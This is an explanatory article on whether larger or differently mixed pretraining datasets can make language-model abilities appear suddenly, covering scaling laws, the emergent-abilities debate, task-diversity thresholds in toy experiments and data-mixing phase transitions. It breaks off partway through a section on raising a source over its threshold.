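# Could larger pretraining datasets make new AI capabilities appear suddenly?

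## What would count as a sudden capability caused by data?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers make one mainly by pretraining, in which they gather a very large body of text and other data, called the pretraining corpus, and adjust the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts that material well. The model develops abilities such as adding three-digit numbers or answering questions in Persian during training, without anyone programming them in. Researchers have argued since 2022 over whether some of these abilities appear suddenly. The debate has mostly concerned model size, but changes to the corpus could in principle have the same effect. An ability might be missing from a model trained on one corpus and present in an otherwise identical model trained on a slightly larger or more varied one.

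### Pretraining in brief

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The usual measure of how well the model predicts is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it after the first three words, and the pretraining loss is the average of this number over all the tokens in a test text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3, and a probability of 1 gives zero, so a lower loss is better.

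The loss measures prediction and nothing else. Even so, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes the other techniques of modern AI as mostly harnessing what this one simple process produces. (Pachocki is chief scientist at OpenAI.)

The compute needed for a training run depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens processed, D. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains the standard approximation, C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of arithmetic operations. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. D counts a token each time the model processes it, so training three times on a corpus of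 one trillion tokens gives a D of three trillion, though the model may learn less from the repeats than it would from new text.

Loss responds smoothly to all this. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to more than 400 models:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" gives a formula that predicts that doubling the training data for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, from 1.4 to 2.8 trillion tokens would lower its loss from about 1.94 to about 1.91. The predicted loss falls smoothly as data increases, so any sudden change must arise from the relationship between average loss and a particular ability.

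A modern pretraining corpus contains trillions of tokens from very different sources, such as web pages, books, code and mathematics. A source's mixing ratio is the share of training tokens that comes from it. Developers choose these ratios and often change them during training. For example, SmolLM3, a small open model, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens in three stages, each with a different mix of web text, mathematics and code.

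After pretraining comes mid-training, a shorter phase in which developers shift the data mixture towards curated material, often mathematics, code or text written by another model. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer requests instead of continuing them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A released model has usually been through all these phases, so it is hard to tell which one produced a given ability.

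### What can change, and how suddenly

"More data" can mean at least four different changes. A developer can add more tokens of the same kinds. It can increase task diversity by adding examples of more distinct tasks. It can change the mixing ratio, for example by doubling the share of code while keeping the total fixed, which leaves less room for other data. Or it can add synthetic data, meaning text that a model has written or rewritten, which may increase or reduce variety depending on how the developer makes it. An experiment can vary these one at a time, but a new commercial model may change all of them at once.

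"Sudden" can mean several things, but a sudden capability can be attributed to data only if it appears as the data changes and everything else stays fixed. Suppose a laboratory trains twenty copies of a model that differ only in the share of code in their training data, which rises slightly from each copy to the next. If a new ability appears around the twelfth copy, the change in data caused it.

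Abilities can also appear abruptly during a single training run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of small open models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They examined five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained ten times from different random starting values. On the simple task of continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability of the right token stayed very small, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. At the same moment, certain attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier text, settled into a useful pattern. Copying those patterns into the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance, so the jump reflected a real change inside the network. Larger models acquired the ability earlier on average,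 and some of the smaller ones never did. The timing also varied from run to run, so the number of tokens processed did not by itself determine when the ability appeared.

Users may also notice a sudden change in capability from one released model to the next. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had improved incrementally in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", so that they could solve many much harder coding problems. This is weak evidence about data in particular, since parameters, RL and the surrounding software can all change between releases. Gradual improvement also looks sudden to someone who sees only the models at the start and end of it.

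A data-driven threshold is a narrow range of data size, variety or proportion over which an ability goes from nearly absent to mostly present while the model and the compute stay the same. A useful measure of how narrow the range is would be the transition width, the factor by which the data must grow to raise the ability from 10% to 90% of its final level.

Suppose a model always processes 12 trillion tokens in training, repeating its data as needed so that compute stays fixed as the corpus grows. With 1 trillion distinct tokens, each read twelve times, it solves 8% of a set of problems. With 3 trillion, each read four times, it solves 72%, and with 12 trillion, each read once, it levels off at 80%. Since 8% and 72% are 10% and 90% of that final score, the transition width is 3. If the same rise had needed 81 times as much distinct text, the width would be 81. Only the narrower transition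 would be surprising, because a laboratory that doubles its distinct text with every new model would cross it within two models but would need more than six to cross the wider one.

### Emergent abilities and the scoring objection

The current debate goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. In one of its main examples, a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations (13 billion parameters). The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at 10²³ operations (68 billion parameters). On a test of whether a word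 has the same meaning in two sentences, no GPT-3 or Chinchilla model did better than guessing, but Google's PaLM did at 540 billion parameters.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots performance against compute or parameters rather than dataset size, because many model families use the same number of training examples at every model size. Its GPT-3 curve is therefore closer to the reverse of a data-driven threshold, since the model grew while the amount of data stayed fixed.

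Wei and colleagues discuss data only briefly. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance on 14 tasks where the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models performed near chance, even though those models had more parameters and used more training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: PaLM's better data, with more code and more languages, and differences in design, such as the way PaLM splits numbers into digits. Nobody had run the experiment that would separate these explanations, because it would cost too much. The paper's closest example of a threshold in the sense defined above comes from earlier work, in which models began to learn a rule of syntax only once examples of it reached a certain frequency in the training data, with parameters and compute held constant.

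The best-known objection came a year later. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that much of the suddenness lies in the scoring. Suppose a task has an answer L tokens long and the marker gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is about p to the power L. For an answer of ten tokens:

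| Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

From top to bottom, the middle column improves by less than two tokens, while the right-hand column goes from failure to success. Small test sets make the change look even more abrupt. At a per-token accuracy of 0.60, the chance of a perfect answer is 0.6%, so the model will more likely than not score zero on a test of 100 questions and appear to have no ability at all.

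Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump became a steady climb, and when they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also reviewed the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had listed for BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of those abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

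This is a strong result, but its arithmetic explains less about sudden jumps than it may seem to. The formula gives the chance of a perfect answer as e^(−Lℓ), where L is the number of tokens in the answer and ℓ is the loss per token. Getting from 10% to 90% means reducing Lℓ from 2.30 to 0.105, a 22-fold fall, whatever the value of L. A longer answer therefore delays the transition without narrowing it. If the loss on the answer tokens fell in inverse proportion to the data, the transition width (the factor by which the data must grow to get from 10% to 90%) would be 22. If the loss fell as slowly as the data term in Hoffmann's formula, the width would be around 60,000, which is far too gradual to call sudden. If an experiment found a width of 3 under exact-match scoring, the scoring couldn't be the full explanation, because the per-token loss must have fallen 22-fold while the data only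 tripled. Multiple-choice scoring can produce a sharper transition, since a tiny shift in probability can put the right option ahead of the wrong one.

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported emergent abilities were mirages, not that language models can't have any. Several later studies found transitions that persist under continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored two broad multiple-choice exams using the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, a squared prediction error. Both measures still showed a tipping point once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that small models learning addition fall into distinct clusters depending on their random seed, and that the clusters remain when the score is the worst loss on any single token.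 *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports a milder case, in which the margin by which a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one generally rises over the same stretch of training as its accuracy. This happens at different times for different grammatical rules, while the overall training loss declines smoothly.

Whether a jump appears also depends on the choice of test. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes models whose behaviour switched abruptly on a purpose-built set of tests, even under continuous scores, while their results on ten common datasets stayed stable. All of these findings come from following training runs or comparing random seeds and models. They make it hard to dismiss every jump as an artefact of scoring, but they don't show that changing the corpus can cause one.

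For many purposes, the cause of a jump makes little difference. Someone who wants a model to carry out a ten-step cyberattack needs all ten steps to work. If the model's success rate per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, its chance of completing the attack rises from about one in three to nine in ten. That changes what people can do with the model, even if the per-step rate rose smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking continuous scores and looking for internal measures that shift ahead of the visible jump before claiming that an ability is emergent. Tracking these measures could also give developers some chance of seeing a jump coming, whereas the pass rate alone may stay at zero until quite late.

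It is not yet known whether data-driven thresholds exist in even roughly realistic training data, as opposed to simple artificial tasks. If they do, they might still disappear in frontier models, the most capable of their time, which are far larger and learn from many sources at once. If the thresholds persist there, someone would have to notice the new ability before the model is in use.

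## How sharp are data thresholds in small experiments?

The clearest evidence for data-driven thresholds comes from artificial tasks, where an experimenter can change one property of the training data and hold everything else fixed. Most of these experiments study in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input without any change to its parameters. For example, the input might pair 2 with 6.1 and 5 with 14.8, then end with an unpaired 3. A model that has inferred the rule (multiply by three, plus a little noise) will answer about 9.

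A model may recognise the rule from its training data, or it may have learned a general method for working out rules. Only the general method gives the model a new capability, because it would work equally well on rules that were not in the training data. Several research groups have studied how many different tasks the data must include before a model learns this method.

### Linear regression with a limited set of tasks

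In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. Each input x is also a list of eight numbers, and its target is y = w·x + ε, where w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries and ε is random noise with variance 0.25. The model sees up to 16 such pairs from one task and predicts each target from the pairs before it.

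Raventós and colleagues drew M tasks from a bell-curve distribution before training and kept that set fixed. Each training sequence used one of the M tasks, chosen with equal probability, with new inputs and noise. The main model had eight layers and trained for 500,000 steps on 256 sequences at a time, or 128 million sequences in total for every value of M. That is 2 million sequences per task when M is 64 and about 3,900 when M is 32,768. Since the model and the compute stay fixed, any difference in ability comes from the variety of tasks.

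Regression suits this purpose because one can calculate the best possible answer under each strategy. The memorising predictor has the M training tasks stored and assumes that the current task is one of them. Its estimate of w is a weighted average of the stored tasks:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Sᵢ/2σ²)

Here σ² is the noise variance and Sᵢ is task i's total squared error on the examples so far. With a variance of 0.25, a task with an error of 1 gets about 55 times the weight of a task with an error of 3, so a few examples are usually enough to identify the right one. But if the current task isn't in the store, the predictor can only output a weighted average of wrong answers.

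Ridge regression ignores the stored tasks and fits the examples directly:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the example inputs, y holds their targets and I is the identity matrix. This is an ordinary least-squares fit, except that the weights are pulled slightly towards zero. No predictor does better on new tasks drawn from the same bell curve.

Up to about 2⁶ (64) tasks, the main model behaved like the memorising predictor, doing as well as possible on its training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, and at 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks it performed as well as ridge regression even on new tasks far from any in its training set. Its training loss was still higher than the memorising predictor's would have been. Imprecise memory of the training tasks doesn't explain the result, because the transformer also beat a version of the memorising predictor that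 spreads each stored task into a small cloud, even after Raventós and colleagues tuned the size of the clouds for new tasks.

The change from one behaviour to the other was gradual. It began at around 64 tasks and finished at around 32,768, a 512-fold range. The transition width must be smaller than that, but Raventós and colleagues describe the change in performance as a smooth crossover. Their "threshold" is the number of tasks at which the effect of adding more sequences per task reverses. To find it, they doubled and then quadrupled the number of sequences per task. In the main model, more sequences made predictions less like ridge regression between 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁴ tasks, and more like it from 2¹⁵ tasks upwards, so the threshold lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks. In a smaller model with four layers, it is near 2¹¹·⁵ (about 2,900).

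If that pattern continued indefinitely, the crossover would steepen with each doubling and become a true jump in the limit of infinitely many sequences per task. This extrapolation is reasonable, but any real training run has a finite number of sequences. The experiment directly measured a slow change in ability with a well-defined turning point.

Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small, lowered the turning point but made the models' predictions worse. Making the small model wider or deeper raised the turning point, presumably because a larger model can memorise more tasks before it needs a better method. Widening the main model did not change it.

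### Does longer training remove the threshold?

Raventós and colleagues trained the small model for 2 million steps instead of 500,000 to test whether the models trained on many tasks had simply lacked time to memorise them. The threshold did not move. With 2¹⁰ tasks or fewer, the model first approached ridge regression, then turned back towards the memorising predictor. The turn came at a step roughly proportional to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so quadrupling M about doubled the number of steps before the turn. Above 2¹⁰ tasks this relationship no longer held, and the model was still getting closer to ridge regression when training ended.

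No finite run can rule out a very late return to memorising. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked inside the network for the cause and found two thresholds. They used Markov chains, which are random sequences where each symbol depends only on the one before. With ten symbols, a task is a ten-by-ten table of probabilities. A two-layer transformer trained on K such tables can either memorise them, work out which one produced the current sequence and look up the answer, or count how often each symbol has followed the current one so far in the sequence, which works for any table.

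With fewer than about 94 tables, the models memorised. Close to that number, runs that differed only in their random starting values split into two groups. Of 64 runs with 94 tables, some soon formed the attention pattern that counting requires, and the rest had still not formed it after 50,000 steps. Hardly any ended up in between. The jump is real for any single run, although an average over many runs would rise more gently. The split resembles the clusters in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

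Gibson and colleagues explain the split as competition between the counting method and memorising. The counting method takes about the same time to form however many tables there are, while memorising takes longer as the number grows. Whichever develops faster early on tends to keep the other from developing. To test this, they slowed the learning of the counting method, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they made memorising easier by telling the network which table was in use, the threshold rose tenfold.

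The other threshold, at about 7,000 tables, depends on the network's capacity. Between 94 and 7,000 tables, the models learned to count first, then went back to memorising with further training. The length of the counting phase grew in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of tables, so it would last about 25 times as long with 6,300 tables as with 3,500. Above 7,000, the network apparently can't store the tables and continues counting. The 7,000 figure comes from a fitted curve, and a separate estimate based on how many tables the models memorised gives about 5,000.

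This fits the regression results well, since the small regression models also approached the general solution before moving away from it. It also means the number of tasks a model needs depends heavily on how long it trains. In the Markov-chain experiment, 100 tables could be enough for a short run, but a model would need about 70 times as many to keep the ability indefinitely.

Later theoretical work finds the same order of events, often with less sharp thresholds. In the mathematical model of *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), the general solution appears first if tasks are varied enough, then gives way to a specialised one. It lasts longer when tasks are more varied. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) describes test loss that rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many. It places the boundary between these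 two regimes where test error is six times training error, which is only a rough estimate. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) varied the number of tasks from 24 to 192 and reports a crossover in which the gap between familiar and new tasks narrows as the number rises.

### The ratio of tasks to dimension

For a simpler network, the location of the transition can be calculated. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, analysed the same kind of regression in a stripped-down transformer whose attention is linear. Let k be the number of distinct training tasks and d the number of entries in each task's list. The quantity that matters is their ratio:

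κ = k/d

Lu and colleagues measure generalisation by a gap, the model's error on new tasks minus its error on its training tasks. A model that relies on memorised tasks has a large gap, and ridge regression has none. When the dimension is very large, and both the examples per prompt and the training sequences are plentiful, the gap becomes:

gap = (1 − κ)(1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) for κ below 1, and gap = 0 for κ above 1

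In this formula, ρ is the noise variance, and c is the number of training sequences divided by the product of d and the number of examples per prompt. The second bracket doesn't depend on the number of tasks, so the gap shrinks linearly as the number of tasks grows and reaches zero when there are as many tasks as dimensions.

Physicists would call this a phase transition because the slope changes abruptly at κ = 1, but the gap itself never jumps. If the ability is measured by how much of the gap has closed, the model has closed 10% at κ = 0.1 and 90% at κ = 0.9, a transition width of 9. With shorter prompts, the slope no longer changes abruptly, and the gap shrinks gradually in proportion to 1/κ.

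The ratio is one because the model has to learn the directions in which tasks can vary, and fewer than d tasks can't cover d directions. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) confirmed this reading in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* by extending the theory to structured tasks, which vary more in some directions than in others. The transition then falls at r/d, where r is the number of independent directions in which the training tasks vary (the rank of their covariance matrix). If tasks have 80 entries but vary in only 40 directions, 40 tasks are enough to reach the transition. The choice of test tasks doesn't change where it falls.

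Performance past that point does depend on the test. Letey and colleagues found that adding training tasks can increase the error when the test tasks mostly vary in directions where the training data varies little. Their measure of the mismatch between training and test tasks also had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the errors of an ordinary two-layer transformer.

Raventós and colleagues repeated their regression experiment with lists of 8, 16 and 32 numbers and found thresholds of roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks. The threshold is proportional to the dimension, as in the theory, but the ratio is about 2,000 tasks per dimension rather than one. These results don't conflict, because the theory's threshold (κ = 1) is where the gap between new and familiar tasks closes, while the regression threshold is where further training stops pulling the model back towards memorised tasks.

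The networks also differed in how much they could memorise. Linear attention has only about d² adjustable parameters, so it can store only about d tasks of d numbers each. Lu and colleagues also found the gap closing slightly below κ = 1 in an ordinary transformer, but that model was small and trained on only 10d² sequences. With d = 20, that is 4,000 sequences, compared with 128 million in the regression experiment. A ratio of one is therefore not a reliable rule of thumb for large models.

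The same theory also predicts a much sharper effect of data size. As the number of training sequences grows, the error on new tasks rises steeply near d², then falls again. This happens when a model trains to convergence on a fixed dataset, and Lu and colleagues doubt that it carries over to language models, which mostly train on fresh text.

### Images, bursts and long tails

Two studies from 2022 had already linked in-context learning to the variety of the training data, using images instead of regression. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the images with a different random matrix and shuffled which label went with each digit, so a scrambled 7 might be labelled 2. The model saw a series of labelled images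 from one task and had to label the next image.

Models trained on few tasks memorised them and gained nothing from the examples in the prompt. Models trained on more tasks used the examples to identify which training task they were facing. Models learned new tasks only if they were large enough and had trained on at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks. One such model labelled the hundredth image correctly 74% of the time on new digit tasks and 62% of the time on pictures of clothing, which it had never seen in training. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

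More tasks were not always better within a fixed training budget. Training often stalled on a plateau, in one case for about 35,000 steps, before the loss suddenly dropped. Adding tasks lengthened the plateau, so a model with too many tasks could still be on it when training ended after 50,000 steps. Kirsch and colleagues removed the plateau by using the same labelling for a fixed fraction of every batch, and the model then passed smoothly from memorising to general learning. This removed a jump over training time, so it doesn't prove that uneven data would also smooth a threshold in the number of tasks. But it shows that one kind of abruptness depended on every task being equally common. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that natural data, including language, contain easy sub-tasks that help in the same way.

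In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied how uneven training data affects in-context learning. Each sequence contained eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by one for the model to label. In "bursty" sequences, the final character had already appeared three times among the eight, as a name tends to recur within one news story and then disappear. The model could either remember the character's label from training or find it earlier in the sequence, which is in-context learning. In-context learning became stronger as the share of bursty sequences rose, and also as the number of different characters in the training data rose from 100 to 1,600.

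They then made some characters much more common than others. Models that were better at remembering were usually worse at looking back, but a single model did both well when the frequencies followed Zipf's law with an exponent of about one. Under that law, the most common item is twice as frequent as the second and three times as frequent as the third, which is roughly the pattern of words in ordinary text. Raventós and colleagues cite this work as identifying burstiness and rare classes as necessary for in-context learning, at least in a toy setting. These results suggest that counting distinct tasks leaves out much of what matters in a natural corpus.

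### Smoother transitions on real text

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, compared grokking on an artificial task and on real text. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right. They used one-layer transformers and, for the text tasks, started training from unusually large parameters to make the delay easier to see.

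The artificial task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. There are 12,769 possible problems. With 1,000 or 1,500 of them as training examples, the model solved fewer than half of the unseen problems, however long it trained. With 2,000, it eventually solved nearly all of them. This one-third increase in data, from 1,500 to 2,000 examples, was the narrowest transition in data size among these experiments.

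Performance changed much less sharply with data on real text. When Zhu and colleagues had a model classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy rose gradually from about 67% to about 80% as they used more of the dataset. On Yelp reviews, cutting the training data to a tenth lowered performance by only about 5%. Larger models needed more of the IMDB data to do well, which matches the effect of model size in the regression experiment.

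Zhu and colleagues offer two guesses about the smoothness: larger datasets let a model learn many more correlations, and language needs messier internal representations than arithmetic does. A simpler reason may be that sentiment allows partial success. A classifier that has learned only that "awful" is bad and "superb" is good will beat guessing, and each further word helps a little, whereas half of a method for modular addition is of little use. If so, the contrast depends more on whether a skill can be learned in pieces than on whether the data is real or artificial. Some skills in natural text, such as exact arithmetic or writing code that runs, may be more like modular addition than like classifying film reviews.

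This evidence also has limits. The models were tiny classifiers, not pretrained language models. On the film reviews, even the smallest training sets gave results well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the experiment shows a weak ability getting stronger and can't show how an absent ability would first appear.

### What natural corpora lack

In each of the experiments with the clearest thresholds, all the tasks belong to one family and are equally common, the test measures a single skill, and the network has enough capacity for the general method.

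Natural corpora don't consist of similar tasks that can be easily counted. Regression tasks differ only in their hidden lists of numbers, so a thousand of them all teach the same method. A web corpus mixes translation, arithmetic, legal argument and recipes, and it is unclear how much practice at one helps with another. As Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a good way of dividing such a corpus into tasks and counting them. Without a count, we can't compare the number of tasks with a threshold, even if one exists.

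Task frequencies also vary widely. If they follow something like Zipf's law, the thousandth most common task appears about one-thousandth as often as the most common one. A growing corpus will contain millions of examples of some tasks when it has only a handful of others, so it would reach any thresholds for those tasks at very different sizes. Overall performance could therefore improve gradually even if models learned each task abruptly.

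Small experiments test a single skill by design, and developers can do the same by tracking one narrow ability. They more often report averages over many skills, which can rise smoothly while individual skills jump.

The effect of capacity is harder to judge, because frontier models and their corpora are both vastly larger than those in the small experiments. In those experiments, extra capacity often delayed the general method by making memorising easier, and the method became permanent because the networks ran out of room for memorised tasks. A model trained on the web has to divide its capacity among all its training data, so it may learn almost nothing from a small source until that source passes a certain share of the data.

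## Can a small part of a web-scale mixture have its own threshold?

Most of a pretraining corpus comes from the web, with a much smaller part from sources that developers choose for their dense, specialised knowledge. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied how much a model learns from such a source as its share of the training tokens rises. The model learned almost nothing from the source until its share reached a certain level, but learned a lot when the share was only a little higher. This experiment comes closer than any other to showing a data-driven threshold in real pretraining, because most of its training data was ordinary web text.

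### Invented biographies in real web text

The small source was a set of short biographies of invented people, with randomly chosen details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. A model can't infer these details or find them elsewhere in the corpus, so it has to memorise them. Gu and colleagues mixed the biographies into either FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value, or the Pile, an older collection of web pages, books, papers and code. They trained Pythia-design models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested each model by giving it the start of a sentence about one of the people and checking whether it completed it correctly.

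The accuracy of the 70-million-parameter model stayed near zero at mixing ratios up to 0.25 and began to climb only above 0.3. The 410-million-parameter model stayed near zero up to 0.3, then reached about 80% at 0.4, so raising the biographies' share by a third took it from recalling almost nobody to recalling most people. That transition is about as narrow as the one in the modular addition result. The two models' thresholds can't be compared directly, because the larger model had more people to memorise and each person therefore appeared less often at a given ratio.

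Longer training didn't help below the threshold. At a ratio of 0.2, Gu and colleagues kept training until the 70M model had seen each biography some 3,000 times and the 410M model had seen each about 200 times, but both still recalled almost none of them. The threshold appeared only when the biographies were mixed with web text. Models trained only on such biographies memorise steadily more of them as they grow, so the failure can't be because the biographies are hard to learn.

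Model size had a threshold too. At a fixed mixing ratio, small models memorised very few biographies, and models above a critical size memorised most of them.

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain these results, because the transition also appeared in the validation loss, which is a continuous score. The jump also happened over too narrow a range for scoring to explain it. Raising accuracy from below 10% to 80% requires at least a tenfold fall in the loss on the answer tokens, but the biographies' share of the mixture rose by only a third.

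Gu and colleagues found the same kind of transition when they replaced the biographies with exercises in computing the slope of a line through two points, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). This result is more relevant to new capabilities than the biography result, because a model that has learned the method can apply it to points not in its training data. However, the skill is very simple, and all the exercises had the same form.

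### Why thousands of repetitions may not help

Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to how a model allocates its limited capacity. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that models can store roughly two bits per parameter, which would give a 70M-parameter model about 17 megabytes, far less than the web contains. Training lowers the average loss over the whole mixture, so it tends to fill this space with whatever reduces that average most. Gu and colleagues compare this to the knapsack problem of filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable set of items.

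Suppose one more megabyte of capacity would lower the loss on biographies by 0.020 or the loss on web text by 0.006. The average loss weights each source by its share of the tokens. At a mixing ratio of 0.20, meaning that biographies make up 20% of the tokens, using the megabyte for biographies lowers the average loss by 0.20 × 0.020 = 0.0040, and using it for web text lowers the average by 0.80 × 0.006 = 0.0048, so web text is the better use. At a ratio of 0.25, the reductions are 0.0050 and 0.0045, so biographies are the better use. The switch comes at a ratio of about 0.23.

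The same comparison in general form gives the critical mixing ratio. Let M be the model's total capacity, m the part that holds biographies and r the mixing ratio. The calculation needs two assumptions:

- Web loss follows a power law in the capacity x available for web text, E + A/x^α, so each further unit of capacity helps less than the one before.
- The biographies are equally common and unrelated to each other, so each unit of capacity lowers the biography loss by the same amount, g, until the model has stored them all.

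If B is the biography loss when the model has stored none of them, the average loss is:

r(B − gm) + (1 − r)(E + A/(M − m)^α)

Moving a small unit of capacity from web text to biographies gains rg and costs (1 − r)αA/(M − m)^(α+1). For a model that has stored no biographies, m is zero, and the move pays off only if:

r/(1 − r) > (αA/g) × 1/M^(α+1)

The left-hand side is the number of biography tokens per web token, which is almost the same as r when r is small. Below the critical value, the model with the lowest possible loss stores no biographies. The condition doesn't depend on the length of training, which is why 3,000 repetitions can achieve so little. More repetitions bring the model closer to its best allocation, which includes no biographies.

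Above the critical value, capacity moves from web text to biographies until a little more capacity would be equally valuable for either. At that point, web text gets a fixed amount of capacity, however large the model is, and the rest goes to the biographies until they are all stored. If storing all the biographies takes 5% of the critical model's total capacity, a model just 5% larger than the critical size could store them all.

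The equation also gives the sharpness of the transition when the mixing ratio rises and the model stays the same. The sharpness depends on how much of the model the biographies would fill. The table uses α = 0.283, the value implied by Gu and colleagues' predicted exponent.

| Share of the model's capacity needed to store the whole source | Increase in source tokens per web token that takes the stored part from 10% to 90% |
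|---|---|
| 50% | 102% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 1% | 1% |

A small source should therefore have a sharper transition than a large one, because storing it barely affects the rest of the model. A specialised source in a frontier corpus would need only a tiny part of the model, so its transition could in theory be extremely abrupt. Real training only approximates the best allocation of capacity, so measured curves should be more gradual. The table's results also depend heavily on the assumption that every fact in the source is equally common.

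The theory applies slightly differently to a procedure such as computing a slope, because half of the procedure may be of little use, as with modular addition. If the procedure takes a fixed amount of capacity, the whole procedure becomes worth learning at one particular mixing ratio.

### The critical ratio falls as models grow

Larger models can learn from rarer sources because the right-hand side of the condition shrinks as M grows. For small ratios, the critical mixing ratio is proportional to 1/M^(α+1), a power law in model size. It falls because a large model has already stored the most useful web text, so one more unit of capacity spent on the web lowers the loss only slightly. Spending that unit on the special source can then lower the loss more, even if the source is rare.

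This is a demanding test of the theory, because α comes from web loss alone and not from the biographies. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the web loss implied an exponent of 1.283 for the critical ratio, and the measured thresholds gave 1.152. The agreement is good for such a simple theory and is the best evidence that the models lacked capacity and weren't merely slow to learn.

Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters learns a source only when its share of the mixture passes 5%. With the measured exponent, making the model ten times larger lowers the critical ratio by a factor of about 14 (10^1.152), to roughly 0.4%. The predicted exponent gives a factor of 19 and a ratio of roughly 0.3%. A source with a 1% share would therefore be almost useless to the 1-billion-parameter model but fully useful to the 10-billion-parameter one, with the threshold at about 4 billion parameters. A small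 trial run could therefore show no benefit from data that a larger model would learn well.

In practice, developers usually enlarge the corpus along with the model, which makes the critical ratio much harder to reach. Suppose the source keeps the same number of tokens while the web text grows tenfold with the model. The source's share falls from 1% to 0.1%, which is again below the critical ratio. The critical ratio falls slightly faster than the share, but each tenfold increase in model size brings the two closer by a factor of only about 1.4. Although the measured and predicted exponents differ only modestly, the model would have to grow by a factor of tens of thousands before the share passed the critical ratio under the measured exponent, compared with about 300 under the predicted one.

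A model is therefore much more likely to start learning from a fixed source if the developer keeps the source's share up, by repeating it or by collecting more text of the same kind. If the developer instead adds web text without enlarging the model, the source's share falls and may drop below its threshold, in which case the added data would remove an ability.

### Raising a source over its threshold without adding tokens

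Developers can also change g, the quantity in the condition that measures how much a unit of capacity lowers the loss on the source. It depends on how often each fact appears among the source's tokens. Gu and colleagues tested two ways of raising g, and both let models learn from sources that had been below the threshold.

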